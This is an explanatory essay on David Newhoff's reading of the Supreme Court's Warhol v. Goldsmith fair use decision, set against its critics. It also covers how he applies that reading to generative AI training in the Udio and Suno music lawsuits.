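# David Newhoff on Warhol v. Goldsmith and AI fair use

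## Fair use, the Warhol decision and who David Newhoff is

David Newhoff is a writer and copyright advocate who publishes the blog The Illusion of More. He argues that the U.S. Supreme Court, in *Andy Warhol Foundation for Visual Arts, Inc. v. Goldsmith* (2023), narrowed fair use, the doctrine in U.S. copyright law that excuses some copying without the owner's permission. He argues that companies that train generative AI on unlicensed works have a weaker defence as a result. Much of the argument depends on how far the Court changed the meaning of "transformative", a term used in that doctrine.

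Newhoff spent more than 20 years in creative services and corporate communications before turning to law and policy, according to the biography on The Illusion of More. He has worked with the Copyright Alliance and CreativeFuture, two groups that campaign for copyright owners, and with a centre for intellectual property at George Mason University's law school. His book *Who Invented Oscar Wilde?* (2020) is about the 1884 Supreme Court case that tested whether photographs could have copyright, and so whether a picture made with a machine could be a work of human creativity. His blog posts are openly partisan advocacy, not court filings or legal scholarship. In *New Guidance on "Transformative" Use in AWF v. Goldsmith*, his post on the decision, he likened the transformative doctrine to a "blob" that the justices had stuffed back into its bucket. Elsewhere he writes of "the anti-copyright crowd".

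### Fair use and its four factors

Copyright gives authors several exclusive rights, including the right to reproduce a work and the right to prepare derivative works, which build on an earlier work as a film builds on a novel. The Constitution lets Congress grant such rights to promote "the Progress of Science and useful Arts", and judges saw early on that this purpose would suffer if authors could forbid every borrowing. English courts allowed "fair abridgements" in the eighteenth century. In 1841 the American justice Joseph Story drew the older cases together. He wrote that a judge should consider what the copier selected and why, the amount and value of the material taken, and how far the copying might hurt sales of the original or "supersede the objects" of it.

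Congress wrote the doctrine into section 107 of the Copyright Act of 1976, largely on Story's lines. It named some typical fair purposes (criticism, comment, news reporting, teaching, scholarship and research) and told courts to consider four factors:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial or for nonprofit education;
2. the nature of the copyrighted work;
3. how much of the work the user took, and how substantial that part is in relation to the whole;
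4. the effect of the use on the potential market for the work, or on its value.

Courts weigh all four factors together, case by case, in light of copyright's purpose. Fair use is a defence to an infringement claim, so whoever used the work must prove it.

### How "transformative" entered the law

The word "transformative" does not appear in section 107. Pierre Leval, a federal judge, proposed it in *Toward a Fair Use Standard* (1990), a Harvard Law Review article, after a court of appeals had disagreed with two of his fair use rulings. Leval thought that judges had been deciding these cases by intuition and that the purpose of copyright supplied a better test. In his view, a use is justified under the first factor if it serves copyright's aim of stimulating creativity for the public's benefit, which depends mainly on whether, and to what extent, the use is transformative. By that he meant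 that it employs the borrowed material in a different manner or for a different purpose from the original. Merely repackaging a work is unlikely to qualify, but fair use exists to protect those who treat it as raw material for "new information, new aesthetics, new insights and understandings."

Leval qualified the idea from the start. He warned that the maker of a derivative work can always claim to have transformed something, and that extensive copying may still weaken the incentive to create. He also wanted courts to examine each borrowed passage, not just the new work as a whole. He admitted getting this wrong in a case about a biography of J. D. Salinger, where the book's general merit had distracted him from quotations that had little justification of their own.

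Four years later the Supreme Court adopted Leval's word in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994). The rap group 2 Live Crew had recorded a bawdy version of Roy Orbison's 1964 ballad "Oh, Pretty Woman". The group's manager offered the publisher, Acuff-Rose, credit and a fee, but Acuff-Rose refused permission. The group released the song anyway, and Acuff-Rose sued after nearly 250,000 copies had sold. The trial court found fair use, but the court of appeals reversed, holding that the song was too commercial and took too much of the original.

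The Supreme Court reversed again. Justice David Souter wrote that commercial character is only one element of the first factor and counts for less the more transformative the new work is. He described a transformative work as one that has its own purpose or character and changes what it borrows "with new expression, meaning, or message", rather than just taking the original's place.

After finding a new message in the song, Souter also asked whether a listener could reasonably perceive parody in it. A parody comments on the work it borrows from and "needs to mimic an original to make its point", so the parodist has a reason to take from that work in particular. Satire "can stand on its own two feet", Souter wrote, so a satirist who mocks society at large could do so without Orbison's tune and must justify borrowing at all. If a comment has no "critical bearing" on the substance or style of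 the original, the claim to fairness weakens and may disappear, and the commercial side of the use matters more.

2 Live Crew met this test. Souter thought a listener could take the group's taunts as a comment on the naivety of Orbison's romantic daydream. But the group did not win outright, because the Court sent the case back to the lower courts. They were to consider how much of the music the group had copied and whether the parody harmed the market for non-parody rap versions of the song, a question on which neither side had offered evidence.

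In the Warhol case, courts had to choose between two readings that *Campbell* had left open. They could treat "new expression, meaning, or message" as the test by itself, or they could read the phrase together with Souter's search for a reason to borrow from the particular work.

### From a studio portrait to a magazine cover

In 1981 Newsweek hired Lynn Goldsmith, a photographer of rock musicians, to take pictures of Prince, then an up-and-coming performer. Newsweek ran one of her concert shots. Goldsmith kept the others, including a black-and-white studio portrait. In 1984 her agency licensed that portrait to Vanity Fair for $400 as an "artist reference". The license let Vanity Fair print an illustration based on the portrait in its November 1984 issue, once at full page and once at under a quarter page, and allowed no other use.

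Vanity Fair gave the job to Andy Warhol, who produced a purple silkscreen. The magazine printed it with a credit to Goldsmith for the source photograph. Warhol later made 15 more works from the same photograph (13 silkscreen prints and two pencil drawings), and the set of 16 is now called the Prince Series. Goldsmith did not learn of the series until 2016.

Prince died that year. Condé Nast, the parent company of Vanity Fair, was planning a commemorative magazine and asked the Andy Warhol Foundation, which had acquired the series after Warhol's death, about reusing the 1984 image. When the foundation mentioned the other pictures, Condé Nast chose the silkscreen "Orange Prince" for the cover and paid $10,000 for the licence. Goldsmith received neither a fee nor a credit. People magazine paid her $1,000 to use one of her photographs of Prince in its own tribute issue. The justices later cited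 sales like that one as evidence of her photographs' purpose.

Goldsmith saw the cover, recognised her portrait and told the foundation that it had infringed her copyright. The foundation sued first, asking a federal court in New York to declare that it had not infringed or, failing that, that the use was fair. Goldsmith counterclaimed. In 2019 the trial court ruled for the foundation. Comparing the works side by side, the judge found that Warhol had turned a "vulnerable, uncomfortable person" into an "iconic, larger-than-life figure", and that anyone would recognise each picture as a Warhol. Because of this finding, the judge gave little weight to the second factor, which would ordinarily have favoured Goldsmith because the photograph was creative and unpublished. On the remaining two factors, the judge held that Warhol had removed nearly everything protectable from the photograph and that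 the silkscreens did not compete with it.

The Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit reversed in March 2021. It issued a slightly revised opinion that August, after the foundation asked it to reconsider in light of a new Supreme Court ruling on software, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary of *Andy Warhol Found. for the Visual Arts, Inc. v. Goldsmith* (2023). The appeal judges decided all four factors for Goldsmith. They held that an artist must do more than lay a personal style over someone else's picture, and that excusing a work because it is recognisably a Warhol would create a "celebrity-plagiarist privilege". On the fourth factor, they noted that both sides had licensed pictures of Prince to magazines for articles about him.

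### What the Court held

The U.S. Supreme Court affirmed on 18 May 2023 by seven votes to two. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote for the majority. Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts, dissented and predicted that the ruling would stifle creativity. The holding is narrow. The foundation had challenged only the appeal court's ruling on the first factor, the purpose and character of the use, and Goldsmith had abandoned every claim except the one about the 2016 licence and similar commercial licensing in future. The Court held that the first factor did not favour fair use of her photograph in the foundation's commercial licensing of "Orange Prince" to Condé Nast. It expressed "no opinion as to the creation, display, or sale" of Warhol's originals. Goldsmith won the case because the appeal court's rulings on the other three factors stood.

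Sotomayor treated difference of purpose as a matter of degree. Most copying has some further purpose and many new works add something, so a court has to ask how large the difference is and weigh it against the commercial nature of the use. If the original and the new use share "the same or highly similar purposes" and the new use is commercial, the first factor is likely to weigh against fair use, "absent some other justification ...". Such a use can still be fair, because the first factor is only one of four.

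A good reason for copying can take two forms. In the broad sense, a distinct purpose justifies the use because it advances the arts without reducing the incentive to create. In the narrower sense, a user may reasonably need to copy to achieve the new purpose, as a parodist does. This need is clearest when the new work targets the original for comment, but Sotomayor added in a footnote that "targeting is not always required". She cited *Google v. Oracle* (2021), in which the Court excused Google's copying of computer code for its Android phones. Google had used the code in a different computing environment, and programmers needed the shared interfaces to keep using their existing skills.

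The foundation had no comparable reason to offer. Both pictures were portraits of Prince, and magazines used both to illustrate stories about him. The majority accepted that a viewer could see Warhol's Prince as iconic and Goldsmith's as photorealistic, but still found the difference too small in the context of a magazine cover. The foundation also argued that the series comments on the dehumanising effects of celebrity, but it never claimed that the pictures comment on Goldsmith's photograph. Like the satirist in *Campbell*, it therefore needed another justification for borrowing from the photograph. Helping to convey a new meaning was not enough, and Sotomayor wrote that a user must offer some reason other than "I can make it better."

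The Court judged only a particular use of the picture, so a different use could be decided differently. Sotomayor suggested that the analysis might change if "Orange Prince" appeared in an art magazine beside an article about Warhol. She also distinguished Warhol's paintings of Campbell's soup cans, because the company's logo advertises soup while the paintings comment on consumerism and, in part, on the logo itself. But if the foundation licensed one of those paintings to a soup business as its logo, the two purposes would be much the same and the fair use defence might well fail.

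The majority resisted a looser test largely out of concern for derivative works. Congress gave authors the exclusive right to prepare them, and defined them to include any form in which a work may be "recast, transformed, or adapted". Transforming a work may therefore require a licence from its owner, even though transformation can also support a claim of fair use. If new meaning or message were enough, as the foundation contended, the first factor would favour a studio that filmed a novel without paying the novelist, because a film adds images, performances and music and may change what the story means. Sotomayor's examples were adaptations of Alice Walker's *The Color Purple* and a commercial remix of Prince's "Purple Rain". Sequels, spinoffs and musical arrangements commonly add new expression too, and on the foundation's reading transformative use would "swallow" the owner's right. She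 concluded that the degree of transformation needed for fair use "must go beyond that required to qualify as a derivative". Photographers depend on that right for income. Goldsmith had submitted undisputed evidence that they generally license others to make stylised versions of their work, and Warhol himself had paid for some of the photographs he used.

The majority kept this inquiry separate from the question of lost sales, which belongs to the fourth factor. A use with a very different purpose is less likely to take the original's customers, so the first and fourth factors often favor the same side. Sotomayor noted exceptions. The first factor may favor classroom copies even if they meet demand for the original, and straight copying with a weak claim under the first factor may still be fair if the user's showing on the fourth is strong enough.

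## How Newhoff reads the Warhol decision

The Supreme Court heard the case on 12 October 2022. Before it ruled, Newhoff wrote two posts about the hearing for The Illusion of More, arguing that a use should count as transformative only if the new work comments, at least a little, on the work it borrows from. The foundation wanted any new "meaning or message" to be enough. Newhoff thought courts could not apply that standard because nobody could define what it covers.

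### The test Newhoff wanted

Newhoff's chief example was *Cariou v. Prince* (2013), an earlier case in the Second Circuit, the appeals court that later ruled for Goldsmith. Richard Prince, an artist who reuses other people's pictures, had cut up and coloured over Patrick Cariou's photographs of Rastafarians. Prince denied that his works had any message. The judges still found 25 of the 30 works transformative because their expression was new, and held that Prince did not have to comment on the photographs. Newhoff asked how a court should apply a test of meaning and message when the artist will not supply either. He also cited Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes's 1903 warning that people trained only in law should not act as judges of art. Newhoff thought judges and juries could identify comment on the original without judging it as art.

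Newhoff found support for the test in the purposes listed in section 107. He thought that criticism, comment, news reporting, teaching, scholarship and research all imply some discussion of the work used, and that courts should read "purpose" in the first factor the same way. He accepted that the list is not exhaustive. The list also supports the test less than he suggested, since a teacher who copies a chapter for a class usually wants the students to learn about its subject, not to discuss the chapter.

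Several justices had asked whether Warhol needed Goldsmith's photograph. Newhoff answered that Warhol did not. A headshot against a plain background may have suited Warhol's method, but Newhoff argued that convenience to the artist should not count. In his view, an artist needs a particular work only when commenting on it. Otherwise, anyone could put new lyrics to a famous melody and claim fair use.

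### Three lessons from the opinion

Newhoff's post on the decision, *New Guidance on "Transformative" Use in AWF v. Goldsmith*, draws three lessons. One is that new meaning is not enough by itself. Since *Campbell*, many defendants had treated the phrase "new expression, meaning, or message" as the whole test. Newhoff wrote that the Court had put the phrase back in the context of *Campbell*, where the justices went on to look for parody. He concluded that a work without any hint of comment on its source "may not easily justify" the borrowing under the first fair use factor.

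The second lesson is that the Court protected the right to prepare derivative works. Defendants who persuaded a court that their use was transformative had tended to win the whole case, so a loose definition of "transformative" could deprive authors of a right that Congress gave them. Newhoff's example was *Dr. Seuss Enterprises v. ComicMix*, which concerned *Oh, the Places You'll Boldly Go!*, a book that combined Dr. Seuss's drawings with Star Trek. Its creators claimed fair use and lost. Newhoff was willing to bet that they would have asked for permission first if not for the "pervasive fog" around the word "transformative". His point about the harm of unclear law is fair, but ComicMix lost before the Warhol ruling, so judges could already reach the result he wanted.

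Newhoff stressed that courts must judge purpose objectively, by what the user does with the borrowed work. A court should look for a distinct purpose that an observer can perceive, which Newhoff expected would usually be comment on the original. He thought this explained how two such different pictures of Prince could share a purpose. It does not matter whether the singer looks vulnerable in one and iconic in the other, or why an editor prefers one of them.

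Courts still have to interpret a work to find comment in it. Newhoff raised this difficulty in a later post on The Illusion of More, *The Role of Fame in Considering Fair Use*. His example is a jazz musician who parodies "Round Midnight" so subtly that only very sophisticated listeners would notice. Newhoff predicted that an audience of fifty critics and a thousand enthusiasts might be enough to satisfy the first fair use factor. But then a court would have to ask experts what the music means, and he had wanted to spare judges that inquiry.

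In *U.S. Supreme Court Vindicates Photographer But Destabilizes Fair Use* (2023), the law professor Tyler Ochoa noticed a similar problem in the majority opinion. Justice Sotomayor told courts to consider a work's meaning "as reasonably can be perceived", but two paragraphs later she wrote that the outcome cannot depend merely on the meaning a critic or judge draws from the work. Ochoa wondered whether courts were supposed to poll viewers instead.

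Newhoff wrote that the Court had "merely shored up levees already in the caselaw", and he did not say that courts had decided all the earlier cases wrongly. Others saw a bigger change. Ochoa thought the majority had upset a framework that had been stable for nearly thirty years, and *Roundtable on Warhol v. Goldsmith*, published by the art journal Grey Room, describes the decision as having "changed the nature of the fair use inquiry".

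Newhoff's view of *Cariou* is hard to reconcile with the idea that *Warhol* only repaired existing law. In *Relitigating Cariou*, published on The Illusion of More, he wrote that one may reasonably call that decision "dead law" after *Warhol*. The Second Circuit warned in 2021 against reading *Cariou* too literally, but the same opinion restated, and did not overrule, *Cariou*'s holding that a new work need not comment on the original. If the Supreme Court ended that rule, it changed existing law.

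Newhoff supported the majority's account of the first factor but doubted that Warhol had infringed Goldsmith's copyright at all. He thought the silkscreens did not copy enough of her protected expression, which does not include Prince's face. He wanted courts to settle that question before they turn to fair use, and in this case he left it to lower courts and juries. The Second Circuit had already decided it in 2021, holding that the pictures were substantially similar to the photograph as a matter of law.

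### Whether the opinion requires comment

In his first post on the ruling, Newhoff acknowledged that the Court had not explicitly required comment on the work used. He was less careful later, writing in *Relitigating Cariou* that some critical bearing on the original "must be present" for a use to be transformative. He repeated the "must" in The Illusion of More's *The Generative AI Fair Use Defense Under Google Books*, but applied it only to changes of expression. There he treated creating a new and useful tool, such as a search engine for books, as a separate way for a use to be transformative. The stronger version is close to what he had asked the Court to hold in 2022.

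The opinion supports the cautious version. Sotomayor wrote that a purpose may be distinct, "for instance", because the new use comments on the original, criticises it or supplies "otherwise unavailable information" about it. Newhoff quoted this sentence in his first post and still concluded that the inquiry "primarily looks for one element", critical bearing. But a use can supply information about a work without commenting on it, and "for instance" introduces examples rather than a complete list. Each example does concern the original work, which helps his case. A 2023 Harvard Law Review case comment that criticises the ruling also reads the sentence as a limit on fair use where the claim rests on added expression.

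The majority's view that transformation is a matter of degree also suggests that fair use does not require comment on the original. If it did, a use with no critical bearing on the original would have no claim to fairness, rather than a weaker one. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's syllabus, the official summary of the opinion, an independent reason for copying matters most when the two purposes are nearly the same, or when wide circulation of the new work might replace the original or its licensed derivatives. A user with a plainly different purpose has less to justify, and Sotomayor's footnote on targeting confirms that comment is not the only acceptable reason for copying.

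Justice Neil Gorsuch's concurrence, which Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson joined, contains an even clearer counterexample. Gorsuch wrote that the first factor might well favour the foundation if it displayed the same image in a nonprofit museum or in a commercial book about twentieth-century art. Yet "Orange Prince" comments on Goldsmith's photograph no more in a museum than on a magazine cover. Newhoff's separate route for useful tools does not cover this case, because a museum display is not a new tool.

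Lower courts have had trouble with the same point. In 2024 the Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit considered Netflix's use of a video clip in its documentary series *Tiger King*. According to the legal news site JD Supra, the court found the use not transformative because Netflix had commented on the clip's subject, Joe Exotic, and not on the clip itself. That reasoning is close to Newhoff's "must". But in April 2026 the same court ruled for Netflix. The law firm MSK's *Tenth Circuit Affirms Fair Use Defense for Documentary's Use of Video Footage* explains that, under the new decision, documentary makers do not have to target the footage they use.

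### Kagan's dissent and Newhoff's reply

Justice Kagan thought *Campbell* had already settled the matter. She wrote that the first factor favoured the copier when a new work added significant new expression or meaning, although the other factors could still outweigh it. She accused the majority of leaving that inquiry "in shambles". The technology blog Techdirt reprinted much of her argument in *The Warhol Decision* (2023). Kagan imagined a magazine editor choosing between Goldsmith's photograph and Warhol's portrait. She argued that no competent editor would flip a coin, because the pictures look different and convey different things. Sotomayor replied that magazines had chosen many kinds of photographs for their memorial issues, some realistic and some not, and that all of them served to depict Prince.

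Kagan also disagreed about which use the Court should examine. She took the phrase "use made of" a copyrighted work in Section 107 to mean what Warhol did with the photograph in 1984, not what his foundation did with the silkscreen in 2016. She then described at length how artists, including Shakespeare, Stravinsky and Bob Dylan, borrowed from others. She argued that such artists cannot always get a licence, because copyright owners sometimes ask too much or refuse. She predicted that the decision would "stifle creativity of every sort". Sotomayor answered that such claims "will not age well", since the foundation would only have to share some of its proceeds with Goldsmith.

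Newhoff replied that Kagan had asked the wrong question. All artists borrow, he wrote, so the fact that they do cannot decide any particular case. He argued that comparing two pictures side by side belongs in the earlier inquiry into whether one copied protected expression from the other. Kagan had complained that Warhol was "out of luck" because he commented on celebrity culture and not on the photograph. "Absolutely, he's out of luck," Newhoff wrote. "And he should be." He argued that if any difference were enough to win the first fair use factor, every user would win it, and that factor would then control the rest of the case.

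The two disagree most about that last step. On Kagan's reading, a studio that filmed a novel without permission might win on the first factor and still lose the case because it took so much of the book or damaged the market for adaptations, so her rule would not excuse every new work. Newhoff objects to how courts behave in practice. He cited empirical studies, including one by Clark Asay and colleagues, in which defendants who won on transformation almost always won overall. This is good evidence that the first factor had become too powerful, but it does not show that narrowing the factor was the right remedy. The Court could have told judges to take the other three factors more seriously.

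Newhoff's complaint about derivative works is stronger. He wrote that Kagan avoided the difficulty of distinguishing a fair transformation from one that belongs to the copyright owner. Ochoa agreed, though he was sympathetic to much of the dissent, and wrote that Kagan at times "appears to be at war with the very concept of derivative works".

Newhoff returned to the dissent in his post on fame because Kagan had wondered why anyone would want a Warhol about Goldsmith's photograph. He granted that such a picture would have been absurd in 1984, when the photograph was unpublished and viewers could not have recognised the target. By contrast, a film poster showing a pregnant Leslie Nielsen worked as parody because people knew Annie Leibovitz's portrait of a pregnant Demi Moore. Newhoff advised artists to consider how well known a source is before they use it. His example also shows a drawback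 of the comment test. A critic can introduce an unknown photograph in words and then discuss it, but a painter who works from one has almost no way to comment on it that viewers would understand.

To show that appropriation art could survive, Newhoff imagined Cariou suing Richard Prince again. Prince would lose the first factor because his works made no comment, and the second because Cariou's photographs are creative. But he could still win on the third and fourth factors, because some of the works, such as the collage "James Brown Disco Ball", kept very little of the photographs, and none seemed likely to replace them in the market. Some evidence also suggests that artists depend less on fair use than Kagan assumed. Tang (2024), a law professor at UCLA, found that artists who borrowed often sought permission for ethical reasons, whatever the law required. Those who took without asking took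 from corporations, to comment on the power behind the images.

### Critics of the ruling

Ochoa thought that Goldsmith deserved to win, but that the Court went much further than it needed to. It could have called Warhol's pictures transformative and then held that other factors, such as the existing market for licensed reference photographs, outweighed this. Instead, he wrote, Sotomayor quoted *Campbell* selectively. She cut off one quoted sentence just before the words about new expression, meaning or message, and elsewhere replaced Souter's question about whether "the new work" is transformative with one about "the use at issue". Ochoa also feared that her emphasis on commercial licensing might revive the presumption against commercial uses that *Campbell* had rejected.

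Newhoff would answer that Souter's phrase was never enough on its own, because the Court in *Campbell* went on to look for parody. That is true, but Souter also wrote in a footnote that satire and looser forms of parody may need less justification when they are unlikely to replace the original. Ochoa worried that the Warhol opinion appears to limit fair use to works that target their source, and Newhoff reads it that way in his later posts.

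Lunney (2025), a law professor at Texas A&M, made a similar criticism in *Transforming Fair Use*. The foundation had asked whether a work of art is transformative when it conveys a different meaning. The Court instead asked whether one licence for one magazine cover was transformative, and Lunney argued that this change largely determined the answer. He found it "startling" that the majority spoke repeatedly of degree and then found no transformation at all. This is an overstatement, because the majority did find a difference between the portraits but considered it too small. Newhoff, who supported the decision, made the same mistake when he wrote that the Court had found "nothing" transformative in "Orange Prince".

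Lunney and Ochoa would both have let the Court weigh Warhol's new expression against Goldsmith's lost licensing income. Newhoff's rematch between Cariou and Prince uses the same kind of weighing and relies heavily on the fourth factor. He and these critics therefore agree more than their opinions of the ruling suggest. They all think transformation should not decide a case by itself, but they disagree about whether the Court had to narrow the term to prevent that.

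Techdirt objected mainly on free speech grounds. None of the opinions mentions the First Amendment, although the Court has described fair use as one of the safeguards that keep copyright compatible with it. The same message now gets less protection once somebody sells it. Newhoff had answered a version of this argument before the ruling. He wrote that fair use serves free speech by preventing copyright owners from suppressing comment on their work. If it protected every use that expresses something, it would cover nearly all uses, including a senator's unlicensed photograph on campaign merchandise. This is a good reply to the broadest form of the objection, but it doesn't settle the narrower point in the Harvard Law Review comment that the First Amendment protects far more than criticism and parody.

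Techdirt also called the decision a "time bomb", because an artist may make a picture under fair use and an heir may still infringe by licensing it decades later. Newhoff does not address this problem in his reply to Kagan, but Ochoa's account of the statute partly does. Copyright in a derivative work covers only what the second artist added, so anyone who reproduces the whole picture also uses the photographer's share and needs either permission or their own fair use defence. Lunney expects the remaining uncertainty to be expensive, because courts may now have to decide fair use separately for each use of a new work, when one ruling might previously have covered them all. Newhoff thought the decision would give artists clearer guidance. That may be true for someone deciding whether to ask for a licence, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what they can do with a finished picture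 in twenty years.

Lunney would confine the ruling to cases like Goldsmith's, where the copyright owner had already licensed the kind of commercial use that the defendant calls fair. Newhoff reads it much more broadly, and wrote in his first post that its implications were "anything but narrow".

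## How Newhoff applies the first factor to AI training

An AI company would struggle to show that training is a form of comment on the works it copies. Training turns a song or a novel into data for adjusting a model's parameters, and the developer isn't commenting on the work. The companies therefore depend on Newhoff's separate allowance for new and useful tools. In his post about Google Books on The Illusion of More, he argues that AI training does not qualify for that either.

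### The Google Books precedent

The leading case on useful new purposes is *Authors Guild v. Google*, which the Second Circuit decided in 2015. Google had scanned millions of library books without asking the copyright owners. Anyone could search the scans for a word, see which books used it and how often, and read a few snippets of the surrounding text. Judge Leval, who had proposed the word "transformative" in 1990, wrote in the opinion that Google had copied whole books to provide "otherwise unavailable information about the originals", which is a different purpose from giving people the books to read. He held that the snippets revealed too little to replace a book and that Google's profit motive did not defeat its defence. Leval still thought the case tested the boundaries of fair use.

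AI developers argue that, like Google, they copied millions of works in full because they could not otherwise have built a useful new tool. Newhoff replies that people who search Google Books learn something about the books, and some may go on to write their own, whereas what a developer extracts from training works "only 'informs' the machine itself". In his example, users of an image generator trained on Renaissance paintings get new pictures that look like Renaissance paintings, but they do not learn about the originals or find them. In a footnote, Newhoff calls this an oversimplification.

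The distinction suits image generators better than chatbots, which people often ask about books and painters. It also doesn't account for how Google Books worked. A computer searched an index made from Google's scans, and Leval approved the scanning because of what people could do with that index. A court that followed him would judge the training by what users get from the finished model. Newhoff's more serious objection, which does not depend on whether anyone learns anything, is that users get pictures and songs to use in place of human work.

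*Google v. Oracle* suggests that a use can be transformative even if, unlike Google Books, it provides no information about the copied work. Android gave nobody new information about the code Google copied, yet the Supreme Court found the copying transformative because it helped create a new platform. But the justices also stressed that interface code is functional and far from the core of copyright. Songs and novels are much closer to that core, so an AI company cannot simply rely on the decision to defend copying them.

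### What Warhol adds

In footnote 18 of the *Warhol* opinion, Justice Sotomayor rejected the argument that a use is transformative simply because it is innovative. Copyhype's *Not That Kind of Transformation* (2025), a blog post that applies the footnote to AI, quotes her warning that the Court in *Google* "did not hold that any secondary use that is innovative, in some sense," is "thereby transformative". The justices in *Google* had praised Android as a "highly creative and innovative tool" and linked it to the progress that copyright exists to promote, and an AI company can say similar things about its model. Newhoff likewise writes that transformativeness is not about technological novelty. The footnote leaves open whether training has a distinct purpose for some other reason.

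*Warhol* also makes the reason for copying more important. An AI developer needs an enormous number of songs but, unlike a parodist, could usually do without any one of them, so it has trouble showing that it needed a particular song. Google had no special need for any single book either, and Leval excused the scanning because a search tool is so different from a book. The need to justify copying a particular work therefore hurts AI companies most if a court first decides that their products serve nearly the same purpose as the works they copied. In that case, the products' commercial nature would also count heavily against the companies.

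In *Music Making Gen AI*, on The Illusion of More, Newhoff writes that *Warhol* "may have at least sharpened, if not narrowed" the boundary that Google Books marked. Even "sharpened" may overstate the change, because Sotomayor cited Google Books with approval, though she gave copyright owners better arguments against loose comparisons with it.

### Recordings in, recordings out

Newhoff applies the first factor in most detail to AI music. In June 2024 the major record labels sued Udio and Suno, two companies whose software turns typed requests into finished songs. Both companies conceded in their answers that they had trained on some of the labels' recordings, according to Jacobson (2026), and both claim fair use. Newhoff concentrates on Udio because that case is in New York, within the Second Circuit, whose judges have developed much of the relevant law.

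Newhoff quickly concludes that the second and third factors favor the labels, since the recordings are highly expressive and Udio appears to have copied them whole. He allows that a transformative purpose could excuse copying whole works, as it did for Google. But Google used books to produce a research tool, while Udio used recordings to produce other recordings, and both the labels' recordings and Udio's exist for "listening pleasure". The labels argued in their complaint that Udio had no reason to take in their music except to "spit out new, competing music files", and Newhoff agrees.

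Music is a good example for his purposes because someone who opens Udio usually wants a song. Brooklyn Law School's *Music Copyright in the Gen AI Age* contrasts music with language models, which developers train on books but people use for many things besides reading.

Still, the comparison with *Warhol* is weaker than it appears. The works in that case shared a specific purpose, as portraits for magazine stories about Prince, whereas nearly all records share the purpose of "listening pleasure". "Orange Prince" also visibly contained Goldsmith's photograph, but a song from Udio may contain nothing recognisable from any recording. If so, Udio used the labels' recordings only when it copied them for training, and nobody listens to those copies for pleasure. The labels can answer that Udio made the copies to sell music, and that a court should judge the copying by that purpose. The Court did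 not decide in *Warhol* which description of the use is right, because Goldsmith's case did not raise the question.

Newhoff adds that Udio would gain little from winning on transformation, because its commercial purpose would still split the first factor and the other factors would probably still favour the labels. Newhoff treats the commercial element too mechanically. Courts weigh it against the degree of transformation, so a strongly transformative use can win the first factor outright even when it is commercial, as Google's uses did in both of its cases.

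He also counts Udio's failure to pay for a licence as harm to the labels' market. This reasoning is circular unless a market for such licences exists or is likely to develop, because every fair use saves somebody a fee. The labels can now point to real deals, though. *Suno Is Now (Legally) Training AI on Licensed Music* (Boisvert, 2026) reported that Suno was training on licensed music after settling with Warner.

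### The defence Newhoff expected

Newhoff anticipated a good reply from Udio. The company could say that its songs are new and no more replace its training recordings than a Beyoncé song replaces a Taylor Swift song. He called this "a tricky moment for copyright", because copyright protects authors by protecting particular works. If Udio's songs do not copy any of those works, it is hard to say which work they replace.

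Udio (2024) made roughly this argument in its answer to the complaint that August. It wrote that anyone may make a new song from "the basic building blocks of music", and that its service lets more people do so. It also argued that nobody owns a musical style, and that training meant learning about music. The Copyright Act helps Udio because the right in a sound recording does not stop anyone from independently recording new sounds, even close imitations of the original. So the labels' evidence that Udio can produce songs much like famous recordings may prove less than Newhoff suggests, unless they show that the output reproduces their actual sounds. The labels can also dispute whether a generator trained on their recordings makes anything independently.

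In The Illusion of More's *Udio Answers Record Labels' Complaint in Gen AI Lawsuit*, Newhoff responded that a "new" song without a human author is not new authorship, and so does little to serve copyright's purpose. He conceded that style is free for all to use but argued that this rule developed when only human artists competed with one another. He also doubted that Udio is mainly a tool for musicians, calling it a "music toy" for consumers.

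These replies draw very little on *Warhol*. Sotomayor was comparing the purposes of two works by human artists and did not need to consider what follows if one of them has no author. Newhoff answers the hardest part of Udio's defence with an argument he made before the Supreme Court ruled.

No court has yet ruled on fair use in either music case. Universal and Warner have settled with Udio, so Sony is the only major label still suing it. Law360's *Sony Lobs Another Copyright Suit Against AI Music Generator* reported that Sony sued again over thousands more recordings after a judge refused to let it expand the first case. On 1 December 2026 the judge in the original case ordered Udio to give Sony a sample of its prompt and output logs by 18 December, according to Bot Mutiny's *Udio Must Give Sony a Sample of Its Prompt Logs* (2026). The logs record what users asked for and what they received,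 so they could provide evidence on Newhoff's claim about toys and tools.

Universal and Sony are still suing Suno in Massachusetts. Their first case covers 560 recordings, and their second, filed in September 2026, covers more than 60,000. Suno has asked the court to pause the second case until it rules on fair use in the first (PayAuthors, *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit*, 2026). The parties have until 22 June 2027 to file the motions that could settle the fair use question without a trial.

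### The authorship argument

Newhoff first made his authorship argument in February 2023, three months before the Warhol decision. He argued that copyright exists to promote authorship, and that only humans can be authors under U.S. law. Since fair use is supposed to further copyright's purpose, he reasoned, a use that replaces human authors works against that purpose and cannot be fair.

If this is right, a court need not weigh the four factors. Newhoff called this a threshold question under the Constitution, and he assumed that judges would avoid it and do the usual analysis. He rejected the idea that such replacement is just "creative destruction", the economists' term for new industries displacing old ones. He thought it would be "preposterous" for a court to apply a copyright defence in a way that made copyright collapse.

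Newhoff acknowledges a limit to this argument. He said he would "die on that hill" if developers expect their models to make creative works without human involvement, and gave the example of Anna Indiana, an AI "singer/songwriter". But he thinks a person could be an author if they use a model to carry out their own idea, either by writing prompts that contain enough creative choices or by uploading their own work and changing it. He also thinks a model built for this purpose would have a better claim to be transformative under Google Books. He observed that Google's search tool was finished when the court judged it, whereas nobody yet knew whether a given AI product would mostly help authors or replace them.

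That concession makes the argument more reasonable but much less decisive. Many people use the same generator in different ways, and Newhoff does not explain how much authorship is enough. His account of copyright's purpose is also too narrow. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), the Supreme Court held that recording television programmes at home to watch later was fair use, even though the viewers created nothing. The Constitution lets Congress grant authors rights in order to promote progress. A court could therefore value public access or a useful technology even if neither produced a new author.

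Ordinary fair use law can address Newhoff's concern, because *Warhol* makes the incentive to create part of the justification for copying. If AI songs drove musicians out of work, a court could count that against the developer without deciding that the defence was unavailable from the start. But the labels would then need evidence of the damage, which Newhoff's argument was meant to make unnecessary.

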